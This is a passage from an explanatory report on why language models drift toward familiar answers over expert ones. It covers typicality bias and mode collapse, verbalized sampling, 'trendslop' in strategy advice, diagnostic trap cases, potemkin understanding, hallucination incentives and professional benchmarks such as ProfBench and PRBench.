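The last step is to put the biased reward into this formula. The bias term becomes $e^{\alpha \log P_0(y)/\beta}$, which is the same as $P_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise term multiplies every answer by the same amount and cancels. What remains is

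$$P^*(y) \propto P_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

A typicality bias raises the exponent above 1, so training widens the existing gaps between the probabilities of different answers. Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and only the answers' quality changes their relative probabilities.

Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With an exponent of 5, they would be about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

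A better answer can still win. If the rarest answer is better than the most common one by $\Delta$, it overtakes when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} > \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right) \ln \frac{0.5}{0.2}$$

For an answer that starts at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.92 without the bias and 1.83 with an exponent of 2. This threshold is higher for rarer answers. For one that starts at 0.02, it is 3.22 without the bias and 6.44 with the same exponent.

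All this assumes that the ratings reflect the better answer's advantage. If raters can't see that advantage, perhaps because they lack expertise, $\Delta$ is effectively zero in training, and the model falls back on the familiar answer however much better the expert's is. In the knee case, a rater who doesn't know the guideline would see two sensible replies, one suggesting paracetamol and the other a gel, and might well prefer the one they had heard before.

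Sharpening is harmless or even useful when the familiar answer is right. If a model named the capital of France correctly 90% of the time and gave the same wrong answer the rest of the time, sharpening with an exponent of 2 would make it right nearly 99% of the time.

The size of the exponent in practice is unclear. Zhang and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they come from the average log-probability per fragment of text, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

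In the standard model of preferences that the paper adopts, odds of 1.42 correspond to a reward difference of $\ln 1.42$, or 0.35. Training to the optimum would multiply the more typical answer's advantage by $e^{0.35/\beta}$, which is 1.42 if $\beta$ is 1 and about 33 if $\beta$ is 0.1. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, although real training may stop well short of the optimum.

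Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because much of the narrowing happens before preference training begins. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage of training one 70-billion-parameter model, on a scale up to 100%. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training. Fortier and colleagues found that the answers of four models were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only modestly more similar afterwards.

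### How a few documents can plant a theme

Some defaults are uncommon in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories, using five plain requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

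OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. The table shows how many times three of the words occur per million words of text.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

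The later training data is the most likely source of the words, especially the names, but they are far rarer there than in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data, just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share of such stories was 3.0% in the supervised examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage of training.

It is puzzling that under 4% of the examples could shape most of the output. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, and leave the lighthouses as a safe choice.

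Under the sharpening formula, an answer could also come to dominate with only a small lead, provided its rivals are scattered. If one theme made up 4% of a model's stories and 96 other themes made up 1% each, an exponent of 2 would raise the leading theme to 14%, and an exponent of 4 would raise it to 73%. Popular advice could displace expert advice in the same way, if experts vary their recommendations with the case while popular sources repeat a single one.

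Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without the lighthouse stories, so they have not shown that these stories caused the theme. Fortier and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with metaphors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics, and noted which comparisons the model then favoured for five topics, including time and hope. They trained it again with one extra metaphor for each topic.

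When the extra metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, the model gave that comparison in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's sixth choice, the figure was only 1% to 12%. A single example of a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. The researchers tried repetition only for time, where the model adopted an implausible metaphor after five to seven copies.

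A handful of documents can therefore lead a model to produce a theme, most easily when the model already assigns that theme a reasonable probability. This result comes from a small model and very few examples, and commercial training uses far more. But it suggests that adding a few expert answers to the training data would do little to make a model express views to which it assigns a low probability.

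### Answers a model can describe but does not give

A model that always gives the same answer may still have information about the alternatives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose between A and B, picking A 70% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate requests. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of requests. When the researchers ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of requests.

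Jang and colleagues measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Across five such tasks, the average error was at least 0.43 with every method that asked for one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning. When they asked the model to give the whole distribution in one reply, the average error fell to 0.03.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, since the prompt had stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. A test on opinion surveys is more informative because the prompts did not contain the results. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each of 100 questions from real American surveys in the role of 100 different people. The combined answers were off by 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model how the public would divide on each question, the error was 0.22. The model had usable information about minority opinions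 that hardly showed in its individual answers.

The gap between describing and sampling grows with later training. In the OLMo-2 model, the average sampling error was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 at the end. Jang and colleagues also strengthened and weakened the effect of supervised fine-tuning by adjusting the model's internal numbers. Going 25% beyond the developers' version raised the error from 0.32 to 0.41, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning itself caused the increase. GPT-4o is now old, but the researchers saw similar favourite numbers in five other model families.

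An expert's view may likewise be one that the model could describe but almost never gives. Perhaps this happened with the drug trial that models left out in the breast cancer study.

### Some models vary too much

Mode collapse is not universal. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the variety in models' answers with the variety in people's answers to the same questions. Their measure starts from the chance that two independent answers match. If $p$ stands for people's probabilities and $q$ for the model's, the ratio of those chances is

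$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

An $R$ above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and an $R$ below 1 means it varies more than they do. In the earlier example with three answers, sharpening raises the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.50, so $R$ is about 1.3.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four repeated themselves too much, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming tasks, where the researchers scored how similar the programs were instead of looking for exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some of the models were more varied than human programmers.

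Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two chances of a match can't exceed the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from people's. If fine-tuning brings that measure close to zero, the model's answers must be about as varied as people's. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause collapse, and the examples a developer chooses make a large difference.

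This remedy needs a good sample of the desired answers, and it makes the model's answers match those of whatever population supplied the sample. If 5% of people would give the expert's answer to a question, a model that reproduced the public's answers perfectly would give it 5% of the time. To get expert answers, a developer would have to train the model on experts' answers.

### What asking for several answers repairs

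Users who can't retrain a model can still change the request. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, where the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that a request for one joke leads to the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution leads to the most typical distribution, which contains some variety.

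In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a plain request. People rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average rose from 1.83 when the models wrote one joke at a time to 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, whose writing sometimes got worse. On factual questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, almost all the answers were still correct.

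Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers rather than from the probabilities. A plain request for five jokes scored 2.93. For poems, though, adding probabilities raised the score to 2.39, compared with 2.07 for a plain list and 1.90 for single poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many valid answers. When asked for as many answers as possible, up to 50, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the valid answers, and adding probabilities lowered this to 84.3%. For Llama 8B, adding them raised coverage slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%.

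Telling a model to avoid clichés is less effective than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that asked the model to act as a poet known for startling images. The answers became much more varied by the usual numerical measures. Among answers the researchers could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could have been due to chance.

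Banning a model's usual answers can just lead it to repeat different ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found this in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, which looked at characters' names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. When they banned overused names, the models began to overuse others, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success by having the model write each story with blanks for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. This cut repetition by 89% on average. Verbalized sampling doesn't track names between requests, so they added a running count of names already used, which increased the reduction to 95%.

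Names are an easy case because almost any name will do. With advice, someone still has to choose from the list, and the stated probabilities are a poor guide because they reflect how common an answer is rather than how good it is. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states with a probability for each, the figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

A list of treatments for the complete knee question would probably include the gel, but it could easily put paracetamol first. Zhang and colleagues also suggest asking only for answers with probabilities below 0.10, which would bring out uncommon options, including bad ones. If the prompt is vague, a longer list may remind the patient that the type of blood pressure tablet matters, but the model still won't have been told which one they take.

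## Familiar advice compared with an expert's choice

A single answer rarely shows whether a model based it on the details of the case. If a model recommends the gel to the knee patient, it may have taken the blood pressure tablet into account, or it may recommend gels for every sore knee. One way to find out is to change a fact that would change an expert's advice and see whether the model's advice changes too.

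### How to tell judgement from repetition

If the knee patient took no other medicines and had already tried the gel for a month without relief, a doctor would consider ibuprofen tablets, perhaps with something to protect the stomach. A model that still recommended the gel first would be repeating familiar advice, even if it explained the choice well.

The test also needs changes that should make no difference, such as the patient's eye colour or the order in which the prompt lists the treatments. Without them, a model that answered at random would look responsive. A simple score is

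$$D = P(\text{new advice} \mid \text{a relevant fact differs}) - P(\text{new advice} \mid \text{only an irrelevant detail differs})$$

A model that always recommends the gel scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that picks gel or tablets by coin toss changes its advice half the time in both situations, so it also scores 0. A doctor who changes the advice whenever there is a good reason, and only then, scores 1. The new advice might still be wrong, so the test needs an expert's answer to each version of the case.

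### Seven business trade-offs

In the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) argue that models fail this kind of test in business strategy. "Trendslop" is their word for advice that follows management fashion whatever the company's situation. They made models choose between two options in each of seven trade-offs.

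| Trade-off | What the manager must choose between |
|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Looking for new markets, or getting more out of the existing business |
| Centralisation or decentralisation | Deciding at headquarters, or letting local units decide |
| Short term or long term | This quarter's earnings, or investments that take years |
| Competition or collaboration | Taking customers from rivals, or enlarging the market with partners |
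| Radical or incremental innovation | Risky breakthroughs, or steady improvements |
| Differentiation or commoditisation | A distinctive product at a higher price, or a standard one at low cost |
| Automation or augmentation | Replacing workers with technology, or using it to help them |

The researchers presented each choice 50 times to each of seven systems, for 2,450 answers in total. The systems were ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, and GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers reasoned that neutral models would pick each side about half the time. Instead, the models favoured the same side of most trade-offs, with strong preferences for differentiation, augmentation and the long term. The only large difference between models was on exploration, which ChatGPT heavily favoured.

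The researchers then tested ChatGPT-5 further, varying the prompt in over 15,000 trials. They swapped the order of the options, told the model that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. On differentiation and augmentation, the share of answers on the favoured side fell by less than 2% however they changed the prompt. On the other five trade-offs, the answers moved by 22%, sometimes towards the favoured side and sometimes away from it. Most of that movement came from swapping the order of the options, which made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

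Over 15,000 further trials varied the company, which might be a tech start-up, a bank, a nonprofit or a traditional construction firm. Some prompts only named the industry, and others described the company in detail. The company context moved the favoured side's share by 11% on average, again in either direction. Detailed descriptions weakened the preferences but didn't remove them.

When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended both options. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither.

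### Which part of the trendslop argument survives

These results show strong defaults, but not that the advice was bad, because the trade-offs have no known correct answer. Fortune (2026) reported that the models preferred buzzwords to the guidance that best fitted the scenario, but nobody had established which guidance fitted best. The article also doesn't include the full prompts or results, or make clear whether its percentages are percentage points. There seems to be no accompanying technical paper.

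An even split is the wrong standard for judging answers to a question that gives no details about the company. Suppose 60% of companies would do better to differentiate. Always recommending differentiation would be right 60% of the time, while splitting the recommendations evenly would be right 50% of the time. The best policy would therefore give the same answer in all 50 runs.

The trials with different companies are better evidence, since they come close to changing the facts. But the article doesn't identify which companies an expert would have advised differently, and an average shift of 11% could be consistent with excellent judgement. Suppose low cost was the right strategy for one of eight companies. If the model's preference for differentiation fell from 95% to 5% for that company and stayed the same for the other seven, the average shift would be about 11 percentage points. The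 same average could also result from giving every company a slightly weaker version of the same advice.

The effect of option order is harder to excuse because it is plain prompt sensitivity. Changing the order moved the answers by 19% on five trade-offs, more than describing a different company did on average, though the two figures may not cover the same trade-offs. Some of the apparent preference for fashionable strategies was therefore a preference for a position in the list.

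Romasanta and colleagues blame popular business writing, which praises distinctive products far more often than efficient supply chains, and the pleasant associations of words such as "collaboration". *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in Strategy Science, likewise argues that models' strengths and weaknesses come from their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. Romasanta and colleagues inferred their explanation and did not test it.

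A first test could replace "commoditisation" with "cost leadership", the name for the low-cost approach used by Michael Porter, the strategy scholar whose work the article cites. "Commoditisation" usually means something that happens to a company against its will, when customers stop seeing any difference between its products and its rivals'. If models chose the approach much more often when it was called "cost leadership", their preference would be partly about the word. It would be about the strategy if they rejected it under both names. The article reports no such comparison.

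The objection to recommending both options is also weak when the prompt gives few details, because a hedged answer can then be the best one. Some companies need both options, and most large firms look for new markets while running their existing business. The article mentions this "ambidexterity" as a possible reason the models disagreed on exploration. The study counted a consistent choice as bias and a refusal to choose as confusion, so a model had no good way to answer a question that came without details.

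Language models from several developers share strong defaults on strategy questions. At least for ChatGPT-5, neither better prompting nor a description of the company seeking advice reliably removed them. A manager therefore can't assume that advice that mentions their industry would have been different for another industry.

Human advisers might do no better. The article likens models to new MBA graduates and junior consultants, but the researchers didn't test any such people on the trade-offs. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition, and found that the models of the time generated and evaluated strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Models could match entrepreneurs and still produce trendslop, because entrepreneurs read the same popular business writing.

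Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to use models to generate more options but to make the choice themselves. In *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, those who had help from a model came up with more alternatives but still had to choose among them.

### One changed fact, two diagnoses

Medicine allows a stricter test because researchers can write cases with a known diagnosis. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick to a familiar solution when the problem has changed.

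Each pair has a control case and a trap case. The trap case keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from its closest alternative, so the correct diagnosis changes. In an invented example, the control patient has chest pain that comes on with effort, which suggests angina. The trap case changes this to pain that eases when the patient leans forward, which suggests inflammation around the heart.

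The researchers started with 226,814 patient records from an existing dataset. They kept those in which the correct diagnosis and its main rival differed in probability by less than 0.5%, so that knowing which disease is more common would not be enough to choose between them. They turned each record into a first-person account and had a language model swap the key findings. They then kept only the pairs of accounts for which at least two of three models agreed that the new findings pointed to the rival disease. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

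The main measure is the bias trap rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{pairs with the control right and the old diagnosis repeated in the trap}}{\text{pairs with the control right}}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 control cases right. In the traps matched to those 80 cases, it switches to the correct diagnosis 48 times, repeats the old one 24 times and names a third disease 8 times. Its bias trap rate is 24/80, or 30%. An ordinary test made up of control cases would measure only its 80% accuracy.

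Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems: ten general models, five medical ones and two agents. They report that leading models were highly accurate on the control cases but had "severe" bias trap rates. GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding in over 35% of its errors. Among the errors where it did acknowledge the finding, the researchers attributed 43% to too little analysis and 22% to explaining the finding away to keep the original diagnosis.

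A model could get a high trap rate just by guessing. If it chose between the two diseases at random, it would get half the control cases right and repeat its diagnosis in half of the matching traps, for a trap rate of 50%. The leading models' high accuracy on the control cases is evidence against this explanation.

GPT-5 was on the panel that checked the pairs, which may have helped it on the test, because a pair was less likely to be kept if GPT-5 missed the point of the changed findings. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The design is still useful because it provides an answer key, which the business trade-offs lack.

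### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

A model can also explain an idea correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this failure after Potemkin villages, elaborate fronts with nothing behind them. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote text that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that it didn't.

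They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. To make this precise, let an interpretation $f$ of a concept mark each possible example $x$ as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation a person might hold,

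$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A keystone $S$ is the smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers everything in $S$ correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct interpretation $f^*$. An exam designed for people would then overstate what the model can do.

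The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, with a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They did much worse at using the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
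| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it twice the share of wrong answers. Models also differed when writing examples, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

Critics object to the premise that a person who can define a concept must be able to use it, since students often memorise definitions for exams. The study also has no measured human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. But hand-picked examples can't show how often people would fail the same tasks. Some labels are also debatable. For psychological biases, hired behavioural scientists decided which ones appeared in 40 Reddit posts by people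 asking whether they were overreacting.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This only modestly improved the models' chances of passing the next stage, answering ten more questions correctly. But that stage is hard to pass, since a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

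Another experiment avoids the problem of debatable labels by comparing a model with itself. The researchers had each model write an example or a counterexample of a concept, and then asked it in a separate request whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. (The published scores are again double these figures.)

Consistency did not guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, contradicted itself 2% of the time, compared with about 6% for DeepSeek-V3. But it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, and the two models did about equally well at writing examples.

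In a final experiment, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a mistake in either the answer or the grade would show a misunderstanding. But a badly written question or an arithmetic error could also cause a mismatch, so this figure is weaker evidence than the failures on the main tasks.

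The study shows that a correct explanation of an idea was poor evidence that these models could apply it. The models are all old now, and without a human baseline the study can't show that their understanding was less human than a student's.

### Faults that show only on close reading

Correct vocabulary and format can make such failures hard to see in a professional document. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) compared engineering documents written by experts with versions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude. The experts' documents described Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that the US Defense Acquisition University created for teaching. The researchers split the documents into 52 passages, gave each model a general briefing on the vehicle and its missions, and had it write its own version of every passage.

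The researchers measured similarity with MAUVE, a program that compares the statistical patterns of two collections of text and gives a score of 1 when they are identical. With the first two sets of prompts, no model scored above 0.0003. With the third set, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. The main change was a length limit for each passage, such as "no more than four sentences", so the scores do not measure expertise.

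Two reviewers then read the Claude passages from the highest-scoring set beside the experts' versions. A third person combined their findings into three kinds of fault: setting detailed requirements too early, giving numbers without any basis, and adding unnecessary demands. Some of the differences were large:

| Subject | Experts' minimum target and goal | Claude's minimum target and goal |
|---|---|---|
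| Cost of one vehicle | $0.6 million; $0.5 million | $383 million; $351 million |
| Total cost of ownership | $3.5 billion; $3 billion | $25 million; $15 million |
| Protecting forces | Over 95% chance of detecting mines; over 99% | Reduce losses of people, equipment and infrastructure from attack, accidents, disasters and disease; no figures |
| Logistics | Available over 80% of the time; over 95% | 96 hours without resupply; 336 hours |

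Each of Claude's cost passages looks professional, with a minimum target, a goal and a rationale. Only someone who compared the two would notice that a single vehicle costs about 15 times as much as the whole programme. (The researchers requested each passage separately, so the model couldn't check one against the other.)

The passage on protection shows most clearly how Claude listed themes where the experts made a choice. The experts picked the vehicle's ability to find mines and set a figure that a test could check. Claude's version covers almost everything an army might want to protect, and no test could show whether the vehicle had met the target. Topcu and colleagues call such writing "echoing back themes".

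The logistics passage has the same gap between explaining and using that Mancoridis and colleagues found. The experts calculated availability as

$$A = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{repair time} + \text{supply delays}}$$

A vehicle that runs for 80 hours between failures, takes 5 hours to repair and waits 15 hours for parts has an availability of 80/100, or 0.80. Claude's version mentions all three quantities but never combines them. Instead, it sets a target for hours without resupply and doesn't connect that target to them.

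Some of the differences came from vague prompts. For a "very brief" passage on the "Environmental" attribute, the experts wrote about environmental law and Claude wrote about heat, sand and rain. Topcu and colleagues admit that the prompt was fairly vague and that US defence guidance counts weather as an environmental factor. The briefing also contained no prices, so Claude had no basis for its cost figures. It should have pointed that out.

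The reviewers' criticism of early requirements is less convincing. They objected to statements that the vehicle "shall" do something, because the document should describe needs at this stage. But several of the experts' own passages use "shall" in the same way.

The reviewers also knew that a model had written the passages, which may have made them more critical. They judged some passages acceptable, including one on the vehicle's military role. The study used one set of expert documents and did not measure how much the answers varied between runs. Topcu and colleagues expected later models to keep giving baseless numbers and unnecessary demands, but no one seems to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models.

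## Questions that need specialist knowledge

Claude's logistics passage set no availability target, but it listed every quantity in the availability formula, so Claude probably wasn't missing a fact. Even with a complete prompt, a model can fail a specialist question because it lacks a fact, has the fact but doesn't bring it up, or brings it up but doesn't apply it. These failures need different remedies. A search engine can supply a missing fact, but it won't help a model that brings up the fact without applying it.

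### How to tell the three failures apart

The crucial fact in the complete knee question is that ibuprofen tablets can injure the kidneys of someone who takes both losartan and hydrochlorothiazide. The simplest way to test whether the model has this fact is to ask it what the three drugs together can do to the kidneys.

Suppose instead that the model explains the danger well, but recommends ibuprofen tablets without mentioning kidneys when the patient asks about the knee. The model can state the fact but didn't include it here, so adding a sentence about the kidney risk to the patient's prompt should correct the advice. If the model repeats the warning and still recommends the tablets, it is failing to apply the fact.

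Good advice after this hint doesn't prove that the model applied the fact, because the model might recommend the gel to everyone. The test therefore has to vary the case as well. If the gel has already failed for both patients, a model that applies the fact should still advise this patient against ibuprofen tablets but accept them for a patient who takes no other medicines.

| | Answers a direct question about the fact | Gives good advice once the prompt includes the fact | Then changes the advice when the case changes |
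|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the fact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the fact but doesn't bring it up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't apply the fact | Yes | No, or only by luck | No |

If a good answer depends on one crucial fact and luck plays no part, the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{has it}) \times P(\text{brings it up} \mid \text{has it}) \times P(\text{applies it} \mid \text{brings it up})$$

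Suppose a model has the necessary fact in 90 of 100 cases, brings it up in 72 and applies it in 50. Of its 50 failures, 10 come from missing facts, 18 from facts it didn't bring up and 22 from facts it didn't apply. If every prompt included the fact and the model applied it at the same rate (50 of 72), it would succeed in about 69 cases.

Putting a fact in the prompt also hints that it matters, and deciding what matters is a large part of expert judgement. A fairer test would mix the kidney warning with several irrelevant facts, such as that losartan can cause dizziness.

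Researchers seldom run all these tests on the same questions. The breast cancer study came close when it found that models left out a drug trial that at least one of them had information about. The models that could define a concept but not use it also failed to apply a fact they had.

### Rare facts and guessing

Older models lacked many facts, especially rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of those with around ten thousand. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, and its accuracy on the matching questions fell. When models could look up relevant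 text, their accuracy depended much less on how common a fact was.

BLOOM's scores are now out of date, but the pattern in them helps explain why models had trouble with specialist facts. A narrow field produces few documents, and many of its facts appear in only a handful of them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and scoring both push a model to guess when it lacks a fact, rather than admit that it doesn't know. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn in pretraining. Statisticians can use the share of such facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how many the sample has missed. The paper uses this method to argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

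Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than an admission. Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns on average

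$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose an average of 0.6 points by guessing, so it should admit that it doesn't know.

Some tests now measure guessing, such as AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and also tracks how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model from the chip company Nvidia, gives the model a "non-hallucination" score of 78.7 on this test, the highest among the models compared, which suggests that developers can train a model to guess less.

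When a model has to guess, the common answer is usually the most likely to be right, so a scoring system that rewards guessing also rewards default answers such as familiar advice.

### Closed questions and Humanity's Last Exam

Models have become much better at answering hard questions with a single correct answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 such questions from specialists in many fields for *Humanity's Last Exam*. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The best model in the paper answered 8% of the questions correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on the exam when it could use tools, which are programs such as a search engine.

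The two scores aren't directly comparable. Phan and colleagues dropped questions that leading models could already answer, so the early scores were low partly by design, and they tested models without tools. But tools alone can't explain such a large rise, because many of the questions need long reasoning as well as an obscure fact.

The exam's makers have since refined it into HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the best score on the leaderboards of Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, was 60.6%. The same month, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

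A closed question does some of an expert's work by indicating which facts matter. The hummingbird question, for example, names the bone and requires a number. The exam therefore tests whether a model can recall or find a fact and reason from it, but hardly tests whether the model would mention the fact unprompted.

### Professional tasks scored with expert rubrics

Three recent benchmarks set tasks closer to professional work and score the answers with rubrics. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals supplied tasks they might give a junior colleague, each calling for a report of several pages. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that professionals ask or hear from clients. For *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), experts turned problems from their daily work into tasks; most of these experts had ties to Chinese universities.

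| | ProfBench | PRBench | XpertBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | Finance, law | Finance, law, education, engineering and applied sciences, humanities and social sciences, computer science, healthcare |
| Tasks | 80 | 1,100 | 1,346, of which 245 produced the scores below |
| Who wrote the criteria | 38 professionals, with no help from models | 182 professionals | Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them from experts' model answers, and experts revised them |
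| Best score in the paper | 65.9% (GPT-5) | 51% in finance and 50% in law (GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro) | 66.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Newest score | 56.0% (Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi-K2.6, both open models) | 59.5% in finance and 61.2% in law (Muse Spark 1.3) | No newer scores |

The newest ProfBench figures come from *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, and no newer closed model seems to have a published score. The best open model in the original ProfBench paper scored 54.9%, so open models may have gained little between the two papers, though the test conditions may have differed. The newest PRBench scores come from the Scale Labs leaderboards.

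Akyürek and colleagues also report top scores of 39% in finance and 37% in law on the "Hard" half of their questions. They chose those questions because the tested models did worst on them, which guaranteed low scores.

One criterion from each benchmark gives an idea of what the experts wanted:

- A ProfBench task asks for an investment memo on a body that sells bonds to pay for vaccines. The memo must state that breaking the body's own policy on cash reserves could hurt its credit rating.
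- A PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without selling in a hurry. The answer must give the right order for using prearranged loans, with same-day borrowing first and longer loans only if the bank still needs them.
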